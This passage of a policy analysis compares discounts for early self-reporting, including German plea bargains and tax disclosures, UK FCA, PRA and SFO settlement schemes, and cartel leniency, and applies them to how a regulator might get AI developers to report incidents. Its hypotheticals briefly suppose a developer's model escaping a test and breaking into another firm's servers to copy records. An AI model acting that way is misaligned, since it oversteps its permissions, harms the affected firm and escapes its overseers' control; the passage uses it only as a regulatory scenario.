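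The court upheld section 257c itself, but only for the time being, because practice differed greatly from the law. It had commissioned the law professor Karsten Altenhain to survey 190 judges in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, along with 68 prosecutors and 76 defence lawyers. The judges estimated that bargains had ended 18% of cases in local courts and 23% in regional courts in 2011. Weigend and Turner report that 59% of the judges admitted making more than half of their bargains outside the statutory rules. According to the court's summary, 38% of the judges said they did not always check whether a confession was credible.

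Among the defence lawyers, 55% had seen the gap between the two possible sentences lead a client to make a confession that the lawyer was not convinced was accurate. Lawyers may be too ready to believe their clients, so some of these confessions may have been accurate. But the judges who skipped the checks were not in a good position to find any false ones.

The judges put the usual reduction at between a quarter and a third, much like the upper part of the English scale. Universität Tübingen's *Fragwürdige Absprachen vor Gericht* (2020) describes a later survey, conducted for the federal justice ministry, of more than 1,500 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers across Germany. They put the reduction lower, at about 20%, which would cut a 72-month sentence to 57.6 months. Both figures rest on practitioners' estimates of what a sentence would otherwise have been, so the difference does not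 show that discounts shrank.

Informal deals also persisted. Fewer than half of those questioned in 2020 said they avoided them entirely, and 58% said everyone involved in a bargain already knew the exact sentence, although the law forbids the court to fix it in advance. Jörg Kinzig, the criminologist whose team ran the survey, called for reform, and the ministry said it would examine whether more rules were necessary.

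Neither section 257c nor the rule of thumb ties the reduction to a date, and bargaining can reward delay. Weigend and Turner note that a defendant who confessed at the police station has nothing left to negotiate with. A defendant who stays silent until the trial can still offer the judges a confession that would spare them weeks of hearings. If an AI regulator negotiated each discount case by case, developers would similarly have a reason to withhold what they knew until they were promised one.

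### Informing on others before the trial

Section 46b of the Criminal Code lets a court reduce the sentence of an offender who helps to solve or prevent a serious crime, but only if the offender gives the information before the court formally opens the main proceedings, the step that sends the case to trial. For an offence that carries one to fifteen years in prison, the reduction lowers the minimum to three months and the maximum to eleven years and three months. In some cases the court can impose no punishment at all. Judges must also consider how early the information came, so an offender who meets the deadline may still gain by disclosing sooner.

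The discount under section 46b is for information about other people. In November 2023 the BGH (2023) considered the case of a robber who had taken €760 from a petrol station using an unloaded airsoft pistol. Six weeks after the robbery, police found the robber hiding in a car following a break-in at a hairdresser's. The robber confessed to the robbery, the break-in and another attempted at about the same time, before police had grounds to suspect them of any of these crimes. The confession led officers to the pistol and allowed them to return the hairdresser's stolen goods. The trial court applied section 46b, but the BGH overturned that part of the sentence because the robber had acted alone and had exposed nobody else. The confession counted only under section 46.

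Like the accountant in the English example, such a person can expect some credit, but no fixed amount.

Naming accomplices quickly can make a large difference to the sentence. In a decision in the legal database Omnilex (2022), a defendant had named two accomplices on the day of arrest. The trial court treated this only as an early confession, and the higher court sent the case back for resentencing because section 46b might have applied. Remorse matters less under section 46b than under section 46. The BGH (2020) confirmed that motive does not matter under the similar rule in drug law on which parliament modelled section 46b. An offender who talks out of fear of punishment, or because an interrogator pressed them, can still qualify.

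### Immunity until the tax office finds out

Under section 371 of the Fiscal Code, tax evaders escape punishment altogether if they correct their past returns in full and pay the tax with interest before the authorities detect the evasion or start to investigate it. If the evaded tax exceeds a threshold, they must also pay a surcharge for the prosecutor to drop the case. In January 2015 parliament lowered that threshold from €50,000 to €25,000 per offence and raised the surcharge from 5% to between 10% and 20%.

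An incomplete correction can fail altogether. Uli Hoeneß, then president of the football club Bayern Munich, filed a voluntary disclosure in January 2013. The court found it inadequate and, as Wittig recounts, sentenced him to three and a half years in prison in March 2014.

From 2010, German states bought CDs of customer data from people inside Swiss banks. North Rhine-Westphalia bought the most and shared what it found with the others. The purchases offer a test of what makes people report, because each one suddenly raised the risk of detection while the reward for coming forward stayed the same.

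Bethmann and Kvasnicka (2026), in *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures*, compared the dates on which the press revealed ten state purchases of bank data with the monthly number of disclosures by North Rhine-Westphalia residents with Swiss accounts. Disclosures were 254% higher in the month after the news of a purchase than the model predicted without one, and 212% higher in the second month. The effect had faded by the fifth. Disclosures did not rise significantly in the month before the news, which suggests that evaders had not expected it. People came forward sooner when reports linked the data to particular banks.

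Residents of the state made 22,487 such disclosures between January 2010 and November 2015. Bethmann and Kvasnicka attribute 11,298 of them, about half, to the purchases. Those disclosures brought in €576m in extra tax, an average of €51,000 each, while the data cost less than €20m.

The study had no comparison group, because every state received the data. The estimate therefore depends on how accurate its model of the underlying trend is, and some other event could have coincided with a purchase. But the same pattern followed purchases in eight months, and it remained without the first seven months of data, which included the largest surge. Google searches for the German word for voluntary disclosure also jumped in the month of the news.

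The response could fade quickly. In Bremen, the Senate counted 151 disclosures of Swiss investment income in 2010, 17 in 2011 and 22 in 2012. The threat from the first CDs had receded by then, but Parliament had also tightened the rules in 2011, and Germany was negotiating a treaty that would have let people settle tax on old Swiss accounts with a lump sum.

Some evaders may have been waiting for that treaty. After it failed in the upper house in November 2012, disclosures in North Rhine-Westphalia were more than twice as high as Bethmann and Kvasnicka's model otherwise predicted. The estimate is imprecise, and it may include the effect of the Hoeneß case, which became public a few months later. The Local's *Tax evaders copy Bayern boss and confess* (2013) reported that experts thought both the Hoeneß case and the data purchases could have prompted disclosures. Still, the result fits the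 timing condition from the first section, because expecting a better deal later has the same effect as a rising discount and gives people a reason to wait.

### Fear of detection or the size of the reward?

The national totals seem at first to show that people care a good deal about the reward. dpa's *Taxes* (2016) gives figures from a newspaper survey of the state finance ministries:

| Year | Voluntary tax disclosures in Germany |
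|---|---|
| 2014 | about 40,000 |
| 2015 | 15,120 |
| 2016, incomplete | 4,373 |

dpa gives the stricter rules of January 2015 as one reason for the fall. They could have reduced later numbers and also raised the 2014 figure, if people hurried to report under the old terms. The annual counts by tax office in the Niedersächsisches Finanzministerium's *Anlage zur Presseinformation „Jahresbilanz Selbstanzeigen 2015* (2016) mostly follow the same course, though unevenly. The Hannover-Nord office received 87 disclosures in 2013, 117 in 2014 and 41 in 2015. Göttingen received 73, 116 and 107.

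But the stricter rules cannot easily explain why the numbers kept falling. In Bavaria, 1,712 people came forward in the first nine months of 2015 and only 379 in the same months of 2016, although the rules were the same in both years. More likely, most of the people who felt at risk had already come forward.

The monthly figures from North Rhine-Westphalia also suggest that fear of detection prompted disclosures. The state's finance minister had expected disclosures to drop in January 2015, when the new rules took effect, but they surged. Bethmann and Kvasnicka think a data purchase in December 2014 caused the surge. If the approaching deadline had been the main influence, the surge should have come before the new year, although some disclosures posted in late December may have been counted in January.

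The reporting model from the first section shows why a data purchase could matter more than a surcharge. Suppose an evader owes €100,000 in tax and interest and would consider a criminal conviction as bad as losing another €200,000. Disclosure costs €100,000, while the expected cost of silence is €300,000 times the chance of detection, so disclosure is cheaper only if that chance is above 33%. If news of a CD raises the evader's estimate of the chance from 20% to 40%, the expected cost of silence rises from €60,000 to €120,000, and disclosure becomes the better choice. Adding a €10,000 surcharge to disclosure raises the threshold only from 33% to 37%.

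But a higher risk of detection would not have been enough without immunity, because the same evader would pay the full €300,000 by disclosing and could do no worse by staying silent. The figures show that the higher risk led many more people to disclose when a large reward was already available. Because Germany kept the immunity throughout, the figures cannot show how many people would have disclosed for a smaller reward.

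That risk does not always increase disclosures much. Switzerland joined the automatic exchange of account data in January 2017, but disclosures in North Rhine-Westphalia averaged 40.2 a month in the first half of that year, barely more than the 38.5 a month in the previous half-year. Evaders had had plenty of warning, and many had probably disclosed or moved their money already.

Immunity can also encourage evasion. Langenmayr (2014) found that an American disclosure programme introduced in 2009 increased tax evasion, presumably because evaders knew they could come forward later on lenient terms. Langenmayr's model still predicts that such programmes raise more revenue than they lose. The German evidence on how much they raise is less certain. Bethmann and Kvasnicka calculate that a later version of Langenmayr's study implies a gain of more than €11bn from the 2010 data purchase, although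 revenue from the type of tax in question rose by only €4.7bn that year.

### A scale or a cut-off

The English scale penalises delay even if nothing happens in the meantime. Under section 371, an evader who waits another day loses nothing unless the authorities detect the evasion that day. The difference is clear if both rules apply to the AI developer from the first section, with a base penalty of £10m, a concealment penalty of £5m and a 1% daily chance of outside detection. Suppose that one regulator offers a third off, falling to a quarter after a set number of days, and another waives the whole penalty until outside detection. Outside detection ends the discount under either rule. The expected cost of waiting one more day is:

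| | Scale | Cut-off at outside detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 1% chance of detection | £0.08m | £0.15m |
| Last day before the discount drops | £0.91m | no drop |
| Day with a 10% chance of detection | £0.83m | £1.5m |

On an ordinary day, the cut-off puts slightly more pressure on the developer to report, but only because the regulator waives three times as much. If the developer is confident that nobody will find out, waiting an ordinary day costs little under either rule, and only the scale has a day when that cost jumps. If a journalist starts asking questions, the cut-off becomes the stronger incentive.

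Developers also cannot wait until the last safe day if they do not know when it is. Defendants can predict the deadline in section 46b, like the steps on the English scale, because it is a point in the proceedings, so they can hold out until just before it. A tax evader, whose cut-off is detection, cannot tell whether a bank employee is about to sell a CD of client data. An AI regulator could create similar uncertainty by rewarding whistleblowers or inspecting without notice, but a cut-off at outside detection would do little if developers believed that nobody was looking.

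AI developers might also report too late without realising it. A tax evader who reads about a data purchase does not know whether the authorities have already found their name, and anyone who discloses after that point may give the authorities evidence without gaining immunity. In North Rhine-Westphalia, thousands of people came forward despite this uncertainty. A company facing larger losses that the waiver doesn't cover might be more cautious, since it would be certain to bear those losses but not certain to receive the waiver.

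The demand for complete disclosure is the part of section 371 that would transfer least well to AI incidents. A tax evader can usually work out what they owe from bank statements, but a developer whose model has broken into another firm's servers may need weeks to find out what the model copied. If the developer could lose the whole waiver over an omission, as a tax evader can, its lawyers would have good reason to delay the report until the investigation was over.

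## Discounts for companies in England and Germany

Companies in England and Germany can already reduce their penalties by co-operating with the authorities. Most of the discounts are for settling a case that an authority is already investigating. Like the English plea discount, they are given for shortening the process. Only a few discounts give extra credit for reporting a breach before anyone else has found it.

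### Three stages at the Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, used to give firms a smaller discount the later they settled. A firm got 30% off its penalty if it settled in the first stage of a case, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, according to the FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority's *Implementation of the Enforcement Review and the Green Report* (2017).

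The first stage ran from the start of the investigation until the FCA had worked out a suitable penalty, told the firm and given it a reasonable time to agree, normally 28 days. The second lasted until the firm had replied in writing to a formal warning notice or the deadline for replying had passed. The third lasted until the FCA issued its decision.

A firm therefore had no reason to hurry before the FCA named a figure, since it got the same 30% whether the investigation had taken six months or three years. It could also get the discount without having reported anything. In 2016 the FCA fined Sonali Bank (UK) £3.25m, mainly for weak checks against money laundering. The FCA's *Enforcement annual performance account 2016/17* records that the bank, while already under investigation, had also failed to tell the regulator about an allegation of significant fraud. The fine was partly for that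 failure, but the bank still got the full 30% for settling early.

Few firms or individuals settled in the later stages. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Finances Bill Debate* (2017), Lord Sharkey said that the FCA had imposed 82 penalties in four years. Of these, 66 followed settlements in the first stage and eight followed settlements in the second. The other eight firms and individuals contested their cases, so nobody had settled in the third stage.

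The FCA abolished its 20% and 10% discounts for later settlement in early 2017, on the recommendation of a Treasury review. The review had found only nine settlements in the second stage or later between 2012 and 2014. It concluded that cases either settle or do not, and that dropping the later discounts would make it clear sooner which cases would settle. The FCA added that most late settlements came well into the process, when its staff had already done much of the work.

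On a £10m penalty, the change raised the cost of missing the first stage from £1m to £3m. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation objected that this would pressure firms to settle and penalise them for testing the FCA's case in front of its decision-making committee. The FCA answered by letting a firm agree part of the case in the first stage, dispute the rest and still get up to 30% off.

If the steeper drop had made firms settle sooner, settled cases might have become shorter. They became longer, according to the FCA's *Enforcement annual performance report 2017/18* and the FCA's *Enforcement data annual report 2020/21*:

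| Year to March | Average length of a settled case | Open cases at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25.2 months | 247 |
| 2017 | 23.2 months | 410 |
| 2018 | 32.3 months | 504 |
| 2019 | 29.1 months | 650 |
| 2020 | 37.4 months | 645 |
| 2021 | 32.6 months | 593 |

The growing caseload is a more likely cause than the discount. After a critical report on its predecessor's response to the failure of the bank HBOS, the FCA began to open an investigation whenever circumstances suggested misconduct. Settled cases had also been getting longer before the change, from an average of 16.1 months in the year to March 2015. The averages count from the start of the investigation, so they mostly measure how long the investigators took. If firms agreed a few weeks sooner once they had seen the proposed penalty, the averages would barely change.

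The FCA has recently become faster in some cases without changing the discount. Investigations it closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA enforcement*. The FCA's *Enforcement data* lists ten operations between July 2024 and March 2026 that took no more than 16 months to reach a public outcome, after the regulator had deliberately cut its caseload. These are its quickest cases, not an average, but they suggest that the speed of a settlement depends heavily on the regulator's workload. None of the figures measures how soon firms told the FCA about a problem.

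### Half off for an early account

In January 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, introduced the Early Account Scheme. Under the scheme, a firm can get up to 50% off its fine, instead of the usual maximum of 30%.

The Bank of England's *PS1/24* (2024) sets out the timetable. A firm has 28 days to apply after it receives notice that the PRA has appointed investigators. If the PRA accepts the application, it uses its legal powers to require a detailed account of what happened, with the evidence, generally within six months. A senior manager must vouch for the account. The PRA grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances and does not offer the scheme where it suspects a crime. If a firm decides not to apply, the PRA does not hold it against the firm.

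A full account is not enough to earn the 50%. The firm must also admit early on that it broke the rules, and show that it has stopped doing so. The PRA has published two cases, and they came out differently:

| | U K Insurance | HDI Global |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | £25m | £7m |
| After 15% off for co-operation and similar factors | £21.25m | £5.95m |
| Settlement discount | 50% | 30% |
| Final penalty | £10.625m | £4.165m |

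U K Insurance, then part of Direct Line, had overstated its solvency by almost £100m. The PRA (2026) gave it the full 50% discount; Linklaters' *PRA issues its first fine using the Early Account Scheme* gives the earlier step in the calculation. HDI Global, the British branch of a German insurer, had repeatedly submitted wrong data about liabilities that an industry compensation fund might have to cover. The PRA (2026) praised its account as detailed and thorough. But Linklaters' *PRA fines HDI Global SE and provides key insight into its expectations* explains that HDI had admitted only the facts early on, not that they amounted to breaches. As a result, it paid £1.19m more than the £2.975m it would have paid with the larger discount.

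An AI developer could easily end up in HDI's position. It might be willing to say at once that its model copied another firm's records, but not that it had broken the law by letting this happen, because the other firm could use the admission in a lawsuit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Weighing Up The PRA's Early Account Scheme* (2026) warns that early admissions may limit a firm's options in other proceedings. In the reporting model, a discount that depends on admitting liability may add to the outside losses it is supposed to offset.

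U K Insurance disclosed its mistake quickly, telling the PRA on 8 August 2024, two days after finding it. Within a week of the discovery, the firm had sent a paper on the probable cause, and on 2 September it forwarded an outside accountant's report it had received that day. But the scheme had little to do with the initial disclosure. Insurers have to tell the PRA about errors of this kind anyway, Direct Line was a listed company that had to correct the figures it had given investors, and a firm can apply to the scheme only once the PRA has appointed investigators. The case was not especially quick either. More than 19 months passed between the discovery and the final notice, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer compare with recent investigations by the FCA, which has no such scheme.

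The timetable in the PRA's scheme is still a useful model because, unlike the German tax rule, it does not require a full account at the start. Under a similar scheme, a developer could report an intrusion before it knew most of the facts, and then have a fixed period to complete the account.

### Suspending a prosecution

A prosecutor in England and Wales can offer a deferred prosecution agreement to a company that may have committed fraud, bribery or another economic crime. Parliament introduced these agreements in the Crime and Courts Act 2013, and only organisations can get them. The prosecutor charges the company, but the case is on hold while the company meets agreed conditions. It usually pays a penalty, hands over its profits from the crime, improves its controls and helps with the investigation. A judge must first find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its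 terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. If the company keeps to the terms, the prosecutor drops the charge when the agreement ends.

The Act requires the penalty to be broadly comparable to the fine that a court would have imposed after a guilty plea, so the starting point is the courts' reduction of a third. Sir Brian Leveson, who later proposed raising the plea discount to 40%, approved the first agreement in 2015 and the largest of the early ones in January 2017:

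| | Standard Bank, 2015 | Rolls-Royce, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| How the case began | The bank reported itself | Prosecutors approached the company |
| Penalty before the discount | $25.2m | about £478m |
| Discount | one third | about half |
| Penalty after the discount | $16.8m | £239m |
| Profits handed over | $8.4m | £258m |

Standard Bank's lawyers told the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, about a suspicious $6m payment in Tanzania before investigating it. Rolls-Royce, which had paid bribes in several countries over more than two decades, did not come forward. The SFO contacted the company in 2012 after allegations appeared on the internet.

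Leveson gave Rolls-Royce the larger discount because the company went on to hand over the results of its own investigations, including evidence of bribery that the SFO had not known about and might never have found. A prosecutor has good reason to reward such disclosure, even from a company already under suspicion. If Rolls-Royce had expected a discount of only a third however much it disclosed, it might have admitted no more than the SFO could already prove.

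Standard Bank's agreement was also the first, and the courts gave larger discounts afterwards. In 2016 Leveson gave a 50% discount to a small steel-industry supplier, later named as Sarclad, which had reported itself. A G4S subsidiary that ran contracts for the Ministry of Justice got 40% in 2020, partly because it had been late to co-operate fully. But by early 2017 a company that waited for the SFO to contact it and then co-operated exceptionally well could expect about the same 50% discount as one that reported itself.

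### The same discount for waiting

A discount for companies that are already under investigation makes silence cheaper. Let c be the discount a firm can still get by co-operating after outside detection. Adding it to the model from the first section, reporting is worthwhile when

(1 − d)F + L ≤ p((1 − c)F + L + S).

If c is as large as d and there is no concealment penalty, the right-hand side is p times the left. Silence is then cheaper unless detection is certain, because the firm pays the same amount if it is caught and nothing otherwise.

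A concealment penalty can restore the incentive to report, but it has to work against the settlement discount. With a base penalty of £10m, a concealment penalty of £5m and a 40% chance of detection, the smallest discount that makes reporting worthwhile is:

| Discount still available after detection (c) | L = 0 | L = £5m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% |
| 30%, as at the FCA | 52% | 82% |
| 50%, as for Rolls-Royce | 60% | 90% |

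Every ten points of discount for firms that are caught therefore add four points to the discount the regulator must offer firms that report. A regulator may still want to offer both, because settling with a firm it has caught avoids a long dispute and may reveal facts it would otherwise miss. To get early reports as well, it has to make the discount for reporting clearly larger.

### The Serious Fraud Office's 2025 guidance

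The SFO (2025) has tried to create such a gap without changing the percentages. Under guidance published that April, it will invite a company that reports promptly and co-operates fully to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, unless there are exceptional circumstances. If a company has not reported itself but its co-operation is exemplary, the SFO will only consider inviting it. Knowingly failing to report promptly counts against a company, and failing to report within a reasonable time is a factor in favour of prosecution.

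The deadlines in the guidance are mostly for the SFO. It originally aimed to contact the company within 48 business hours of a report, decide within six months whether to investigate, and finish negotiating an agreement within six months of inviting the company to talks. The SFO has since turned the first two aims into commitments, and now counts the six months for negotiations from the day the company accepts the invitation. It also lets a company's lawyers make preliminary enquiries without naming their client. This should make reporting less uncertain, since one drawback of coming forward is not knowing how long the case will last.

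The SFO sets no fixed deadline for a company to report. If the company has direct evidence of an offence, the SFO expects a report soon after the company learns of it. If the evidence is less clear, the company may investigate further first, but it does not have to finish investigating before it reports. For the developer with an escaped model, logs that plainly show the model copying another firm's records would be direct evidence. An unexplained burst of traffic would justify a few days of investigation. The distinction is sensible, but a company that wants more time can usually argue that its evidence was unclear.

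The SFO also does not treat a report to another agency as a self-report unless the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterwards. Under a similar rule, AI developers that answer to several authorities could lose a discount from one by reporting to another first.

The value of the promise depends on what happens to companies that keep quiet. Suppose that the penalty is £10m, halved whether or not a company reports, and that a conviction would cost another £20m in lost public contracts. Assume for simplicity that a company that reports is sure of an agreement, so it pays £5m. A company that keeps quiet has a 40% chance of being caught. If it believes it would then have an 80% chance of getting an agreement by co-operating, it can expect silence to cost £3.6m on average, less than reporting. If it believes that chance is only 20%, the average cost rises to £8.4m. In this example,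 reporting is cheaper only if the chance of prosecution after detection is above 37.5%.

Companies have had little reason to see a high chance of being punished for staying silent. Firth and Saugman argue in *Corporate cooperation with the SFO* that, in the deferred prosecution agreements reached so far with the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), full co-operation later on often counted for more than the decision to report. They add that the SFO promises only an invitation to negotiate, not an agreement. The Law Society's article *The team at Freshfields look at the SFO's guidance on corporate cooperation* says that the lack of recent SFO prosecutions makes it hard to judge what a company risks by not reporting. Prosecuting a few companies that knowingly kept quiet might therefore encourage early reporting more than a larger discount would.

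The agreements cannot show whether the prospect of lenient treatment made companies report sooner, because they leave out companies that successfully kept quiet and those that the SFO prosecuted or let go. Standard Bank reported quickly, but nobody knows whether it would have done so if prosecutors had been unable to offer an agreement.

### Company fines in Germany

German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but the authorities can impose a regulatory fine on it if a manager commits an offence on its behalf or fails to supervise staff who do. The law caps the punitive part of the fine at €10m for a deliberate offence and €5m for a negligent one. The fine is also meant to take away whatever the company gained, and can exceed the cap to do so.

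The part of a German fine that removes the company's economic benefit can be much larger than the punitive part. In June 2018 Volkswagen accepted a €1bn fine from prosecutors in Braunschweig over diesel engines whose software cheated emissions tests. The punitive part was only €5m, and the other €995m was to remove the economic benefit. Halving the punitive part would have saved Volkswagen €2.5m, or 0.25% of the total. Prosecutors have to estimate the benefit, which may give them room to treat a co-operative company more leniently, but there is no published scale the company could use to predict the reduction.

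The proportions could be very different for an AI incident. A developer whose model accidentally breaks into another company's systems may gain nothing from it, so there would be no profit to remove. Under rules like these, the developer's whole fine could fall within the cap, and a percentage discount would apply to all of it.

German courts can also give credit for what a company does after the offence. In May 2017 the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case connected with an arms sale to Greece, that the fine should reflect how well the company had tried to prevent offences. A court may also consider whether the company improved its controls after proceedings began. Credit for later improvements gives a company a reason to prevent the next offence, but hardly any reason to report the last one sooner, because it can make all the improvements after the authorities arrive.

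For now, investigating its own conduct can be risky for a company in Germany. Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day to look into its emissions scandal, and in 2017 Munich prosecutors seized files from the firm's offices. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to stop them from using the files. A company in that position has paid to produce evidence against itself, with no fixed reduction in return.

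A bill that the German government approved in June 2020 would have given such investigations a monetary value. For companies with an average annual turnover above €100m, it set the maximum penalty for a deliberate offence at 10% of turnover, or €200m for a company with a turnover of €2bn. It would also have required prosecutors to pursue companies they had grounds to suspect, instead of leaving this to their discretion.

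An internal investigation could have halved that maximum to €100m. The investigation had to contribute substantially to establishing the facts, and the company had to co-operate fully and hand over the results, including the main documents. The investigators could not be the company's defence lawyers, and they had to treat employees fairly, for example by telling them that they could refuse to incriminate themselves. A company that met these conditions would also have avoided a public announcement of the penalty.

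The bill would have halved the maximum fine, but not necessarily the fine itself. If €60m would have been right for the company in the example without the discount, the court would have had to choose again from the lower range, and the bill did not require it to choose €30m. A fixed fraction off the fine, as in England, is much easier for a company to plan around.

The bill would have done little to encourage early disclosure. Judges would have considered when a company disclosed its findings, but the company could still have qualified for the discount at any time before the court formally opened the main proceedings. Section 46b sets the same cut-off for offenders who inform on others. In a complicated corporate case, that might be years after the first search of the company's offices. A company that nobody suspected could have waited to see whether prosecutors came, and only then begun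 its investigation.

Lawyers' associations objected to separating the investigators from the defence, and the governing parties failed to agree on the bill before the election of September 2021. The bill lapsed, so no company had to decide whether to disclose under it. The best evidence of earlier disclosure in either country still comes from individual tax evaders who came forward when German states bought bank data.

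## Leniency for offences not yet detected: cartels, pollution and flight safety

German tax evaders can escape punishment by reporting an offence to the authorities before anyone detects it. Competition authorities make a similar offer to companies in cartels. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes one to polluters, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes one to pilots and airlines. Cartel members hurry to report because they fear that another member will do so first, while polluters and pilots have a fixed number of days.

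### Immunity for the first cartel member to report

Cartels are hard to detect because the companies that know about the agreement profit from it, while their customers see only a high price. Under the rules in the European Commission's *Leniency*, the first member to report a secret cartel pays no fine if it gives the Commission enough information to start an investigation. Members that report later can still get a reduction if their evidence significantly strengthens the case. The first of them gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the second 20% to 30%, and any others up to 20%.

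The discount depends on the order in which cartel members report, however long they have kept quiet. The first to report gets full immunity even if the cartel is ten years old, while a member that reports a new cartel an hour after another member gets its fine cut by half at most.

German law is similar. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), the first applicant can receive full immunity, and later applicants can receive substantial reductions that depend on how early they co-operate and how much their evidence adds. A company that forced others into the cartel cannot get immunity.

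Companies can ask for a marker, which holds their place in the queue while they gather evidence. Few could be first if they had to finish their own investigation before applying. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the Commission has generally allowed a month, and may allow longer for international cartels or for companies that can show progress. Its marker protects only a claim to immunity, so companies seeking a smaller reduction are ranked by when they supply valuable evidence. According to Chambers, the date of the marker decides their rank in Germany.

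Like the PRA's timetable, a marker would let the developer report on Monday that its model had escaped from a test, then spend the following month working out what the model had copied.

A company's lawyer can also ask the Commission, without naming the client, whether immunity is still available for a particular product. The lawyer must first promise that the client will apply immediately if the answer is yes. Otherwise companies could ask just to find out whether anyone had reported them, and keep quiet if nobody had.

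Applicants for immunity must co-operate throughout, preserve the evidence and keep the application secret. They must also leave the cartel, unless the Commission wants them to stay briefly so that the other members do not become suspicious. The Commission has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the tobacco company Deltafina, which had told the other members about its application before the inspections.

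Between 2006 and 2022, leniency saved companies €16bn in cartel fines, slightly more than the €15bn that the Commission imposed. The Commission could have imposed about twice as much if it had caught the same cartels without leniency, but it would probably have missed many of them.

### The race in the laboratory

In *Ordered Leniency*, Landeo and Spier (2018) tested whether people report sooner if only the first to report gets a discount. They paired up 288 students in Boston. Each pair could agree to commit a harmful act that earned both of them money. If they did, each student had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it.

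The fine was 900 tokens, worth about $31. If neither partner reported, each had a 40% chance of being caught. If only one reported, the chance for the silent partner rose to 90%. Under strong leniency the first to report paid 300 tokens, and under mild leniency 420, while the second always paid the full 900. One participant's expected fine, in tokens, was therefore:

| | Strong leniency | Mild leniency | No leniency |
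|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Reports while the partner stays silent | 300 | 420 | 900 |
| Stays silent while the partner reports | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Both report at the same time | 600 | 660 | 900 |

Strong leniency makes people better off reporting whatever their partner does, but mild leniency does so only if they expect their partner to report. Two people who trusted each other would therefore both keep quiet under mild leniency.

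Most participants did not trust each other that much. Among those who had committed the act, 90% reported under strong leniency, 76% under mild leniency and 6% with no leniency. Under both leniency schemes, those who reported took between two and three seconds on average. The share of offenders caught rose from 53% without leniency to 96% under mild leniency and 99% under strong leniency.

The result for mild leniency would not apply to an offender acting alone. With a 40% chance of being caught, a lone offender would expect silence to cost 360 tokens and so have no reason to pay 420 to report. The participants reported because they feared their partners would report them. In Le Coq and Spagnolo's laboratory experiment on cartels, combining immunity for the first to report with a high fine deterred people strongly, even when the authority had no chance of detecting the cartel on its own.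 Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

However, leniency did not reduce harmful acts in Landeo and Spier's experiment. Of the 48 pairs in each group, 39 committed the act under strong leniency and 40 under mild leniency, compared with 35 without leniency. These differences could be due to chance, but theory had predicted fewer harmful acts under leniency. Landeo and Spier suggest that some participants overestimated their chance of reporting before their partner.

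### Slower races in Europe

Real cartel members take much longer. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 leniency applications in the Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014. Successive applications in the same cartel were 32 weeks apart on average, and 54% of applications came after the Commission had opened an investigation, so those applicants supplied evidence about a cartel it already suspected.

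The students were strangers who met once, knew all the facts and risked only the fine. Cartel members may have worked together for years. They also need time to collect evidence, and may expect lawsuits from their customers.

A more certain reward seemed to bring companies forward earlier. In February 2002 the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first cartel member to report before an investigation. Before the reform, companies had applied ahead of an investigation in 24% of the cartels the Commission detected, and afterwards that share nearly tripled. The increase remained when Zhou adjusted for factors including economic conditions and the companies' earlier experience of enforcement. The reform made no difference once an investigation was open. But an earlier analysis that Zhou cites found no significant effect, and neither study could include cartels that the Commission never detected.

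Undetected cartels can't be counted, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tries to infer the effect of leniency from how discoveries changed over time. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began. If leniency helps to expose existing cartels, discoveries should jump at first. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should then fall because there are fewer left to find.

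Miller found this pattern in twenty years of American cartel cases and concluded that it was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. However, Lapenta (2023) points out in *The future of leniency programmes* that the method assumes detected cartels are representative of all cartels. The later fall could also mean that the members most willing to confess had already done so, as probably happened with German tax evaders, or that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better.

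### Why fewer cartel members came forward

Lapenta, writing for the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, reported that its members received 58% fewer leniency applications in 2021 than in 2015. The pandemic was partly responsible, but the fall began before it.

The growth of private damages claims may have discouraged companies from applying for leniency. Immunity protects a company from the fine, but not from customers who sue because the cartel overcharged them. The company that reported is often the easiest to sue because it rarely appeals, so the authority's decision becomes final against it first. In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive to make such claims easier. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Cartel Enforcement Policy and Practice* reports a significant drop in leniency applications to the Commission from that year, and attributes it to the directive and the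 lawsuits.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Applications in some countries began to fall before the new rules took effect. They also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed. In a laboratory experiment that Lapenta describes, participants applied for leniency less often when they could face damages claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

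Applications have also partly recovered even though the lawsuits have continued. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. Later OECD figures, which leave out the United States, show a 20% fall in 2024. Combining the annual changes puts applications in 2024 at a little under two thirds of their 2015 level.

The directive does include protections for companies that report. Claimants cannot obtain those companies' leniency statements, and a company with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers. Other cartel members can each be liable for all the harm the cartel caused.

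Limiting the damages a reporting company owes can matter more than a larger discount on its fine. Suppose the fine is €10m, damages claims would cost €20m, and there is no extra penalty for concealment. Even with full immunity from the fine, a company that reports pays €20m, while one that is caught pays €30m. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is at least 67%. If the law limits the reporter's damages to €5m, the threshold falls to 17%.

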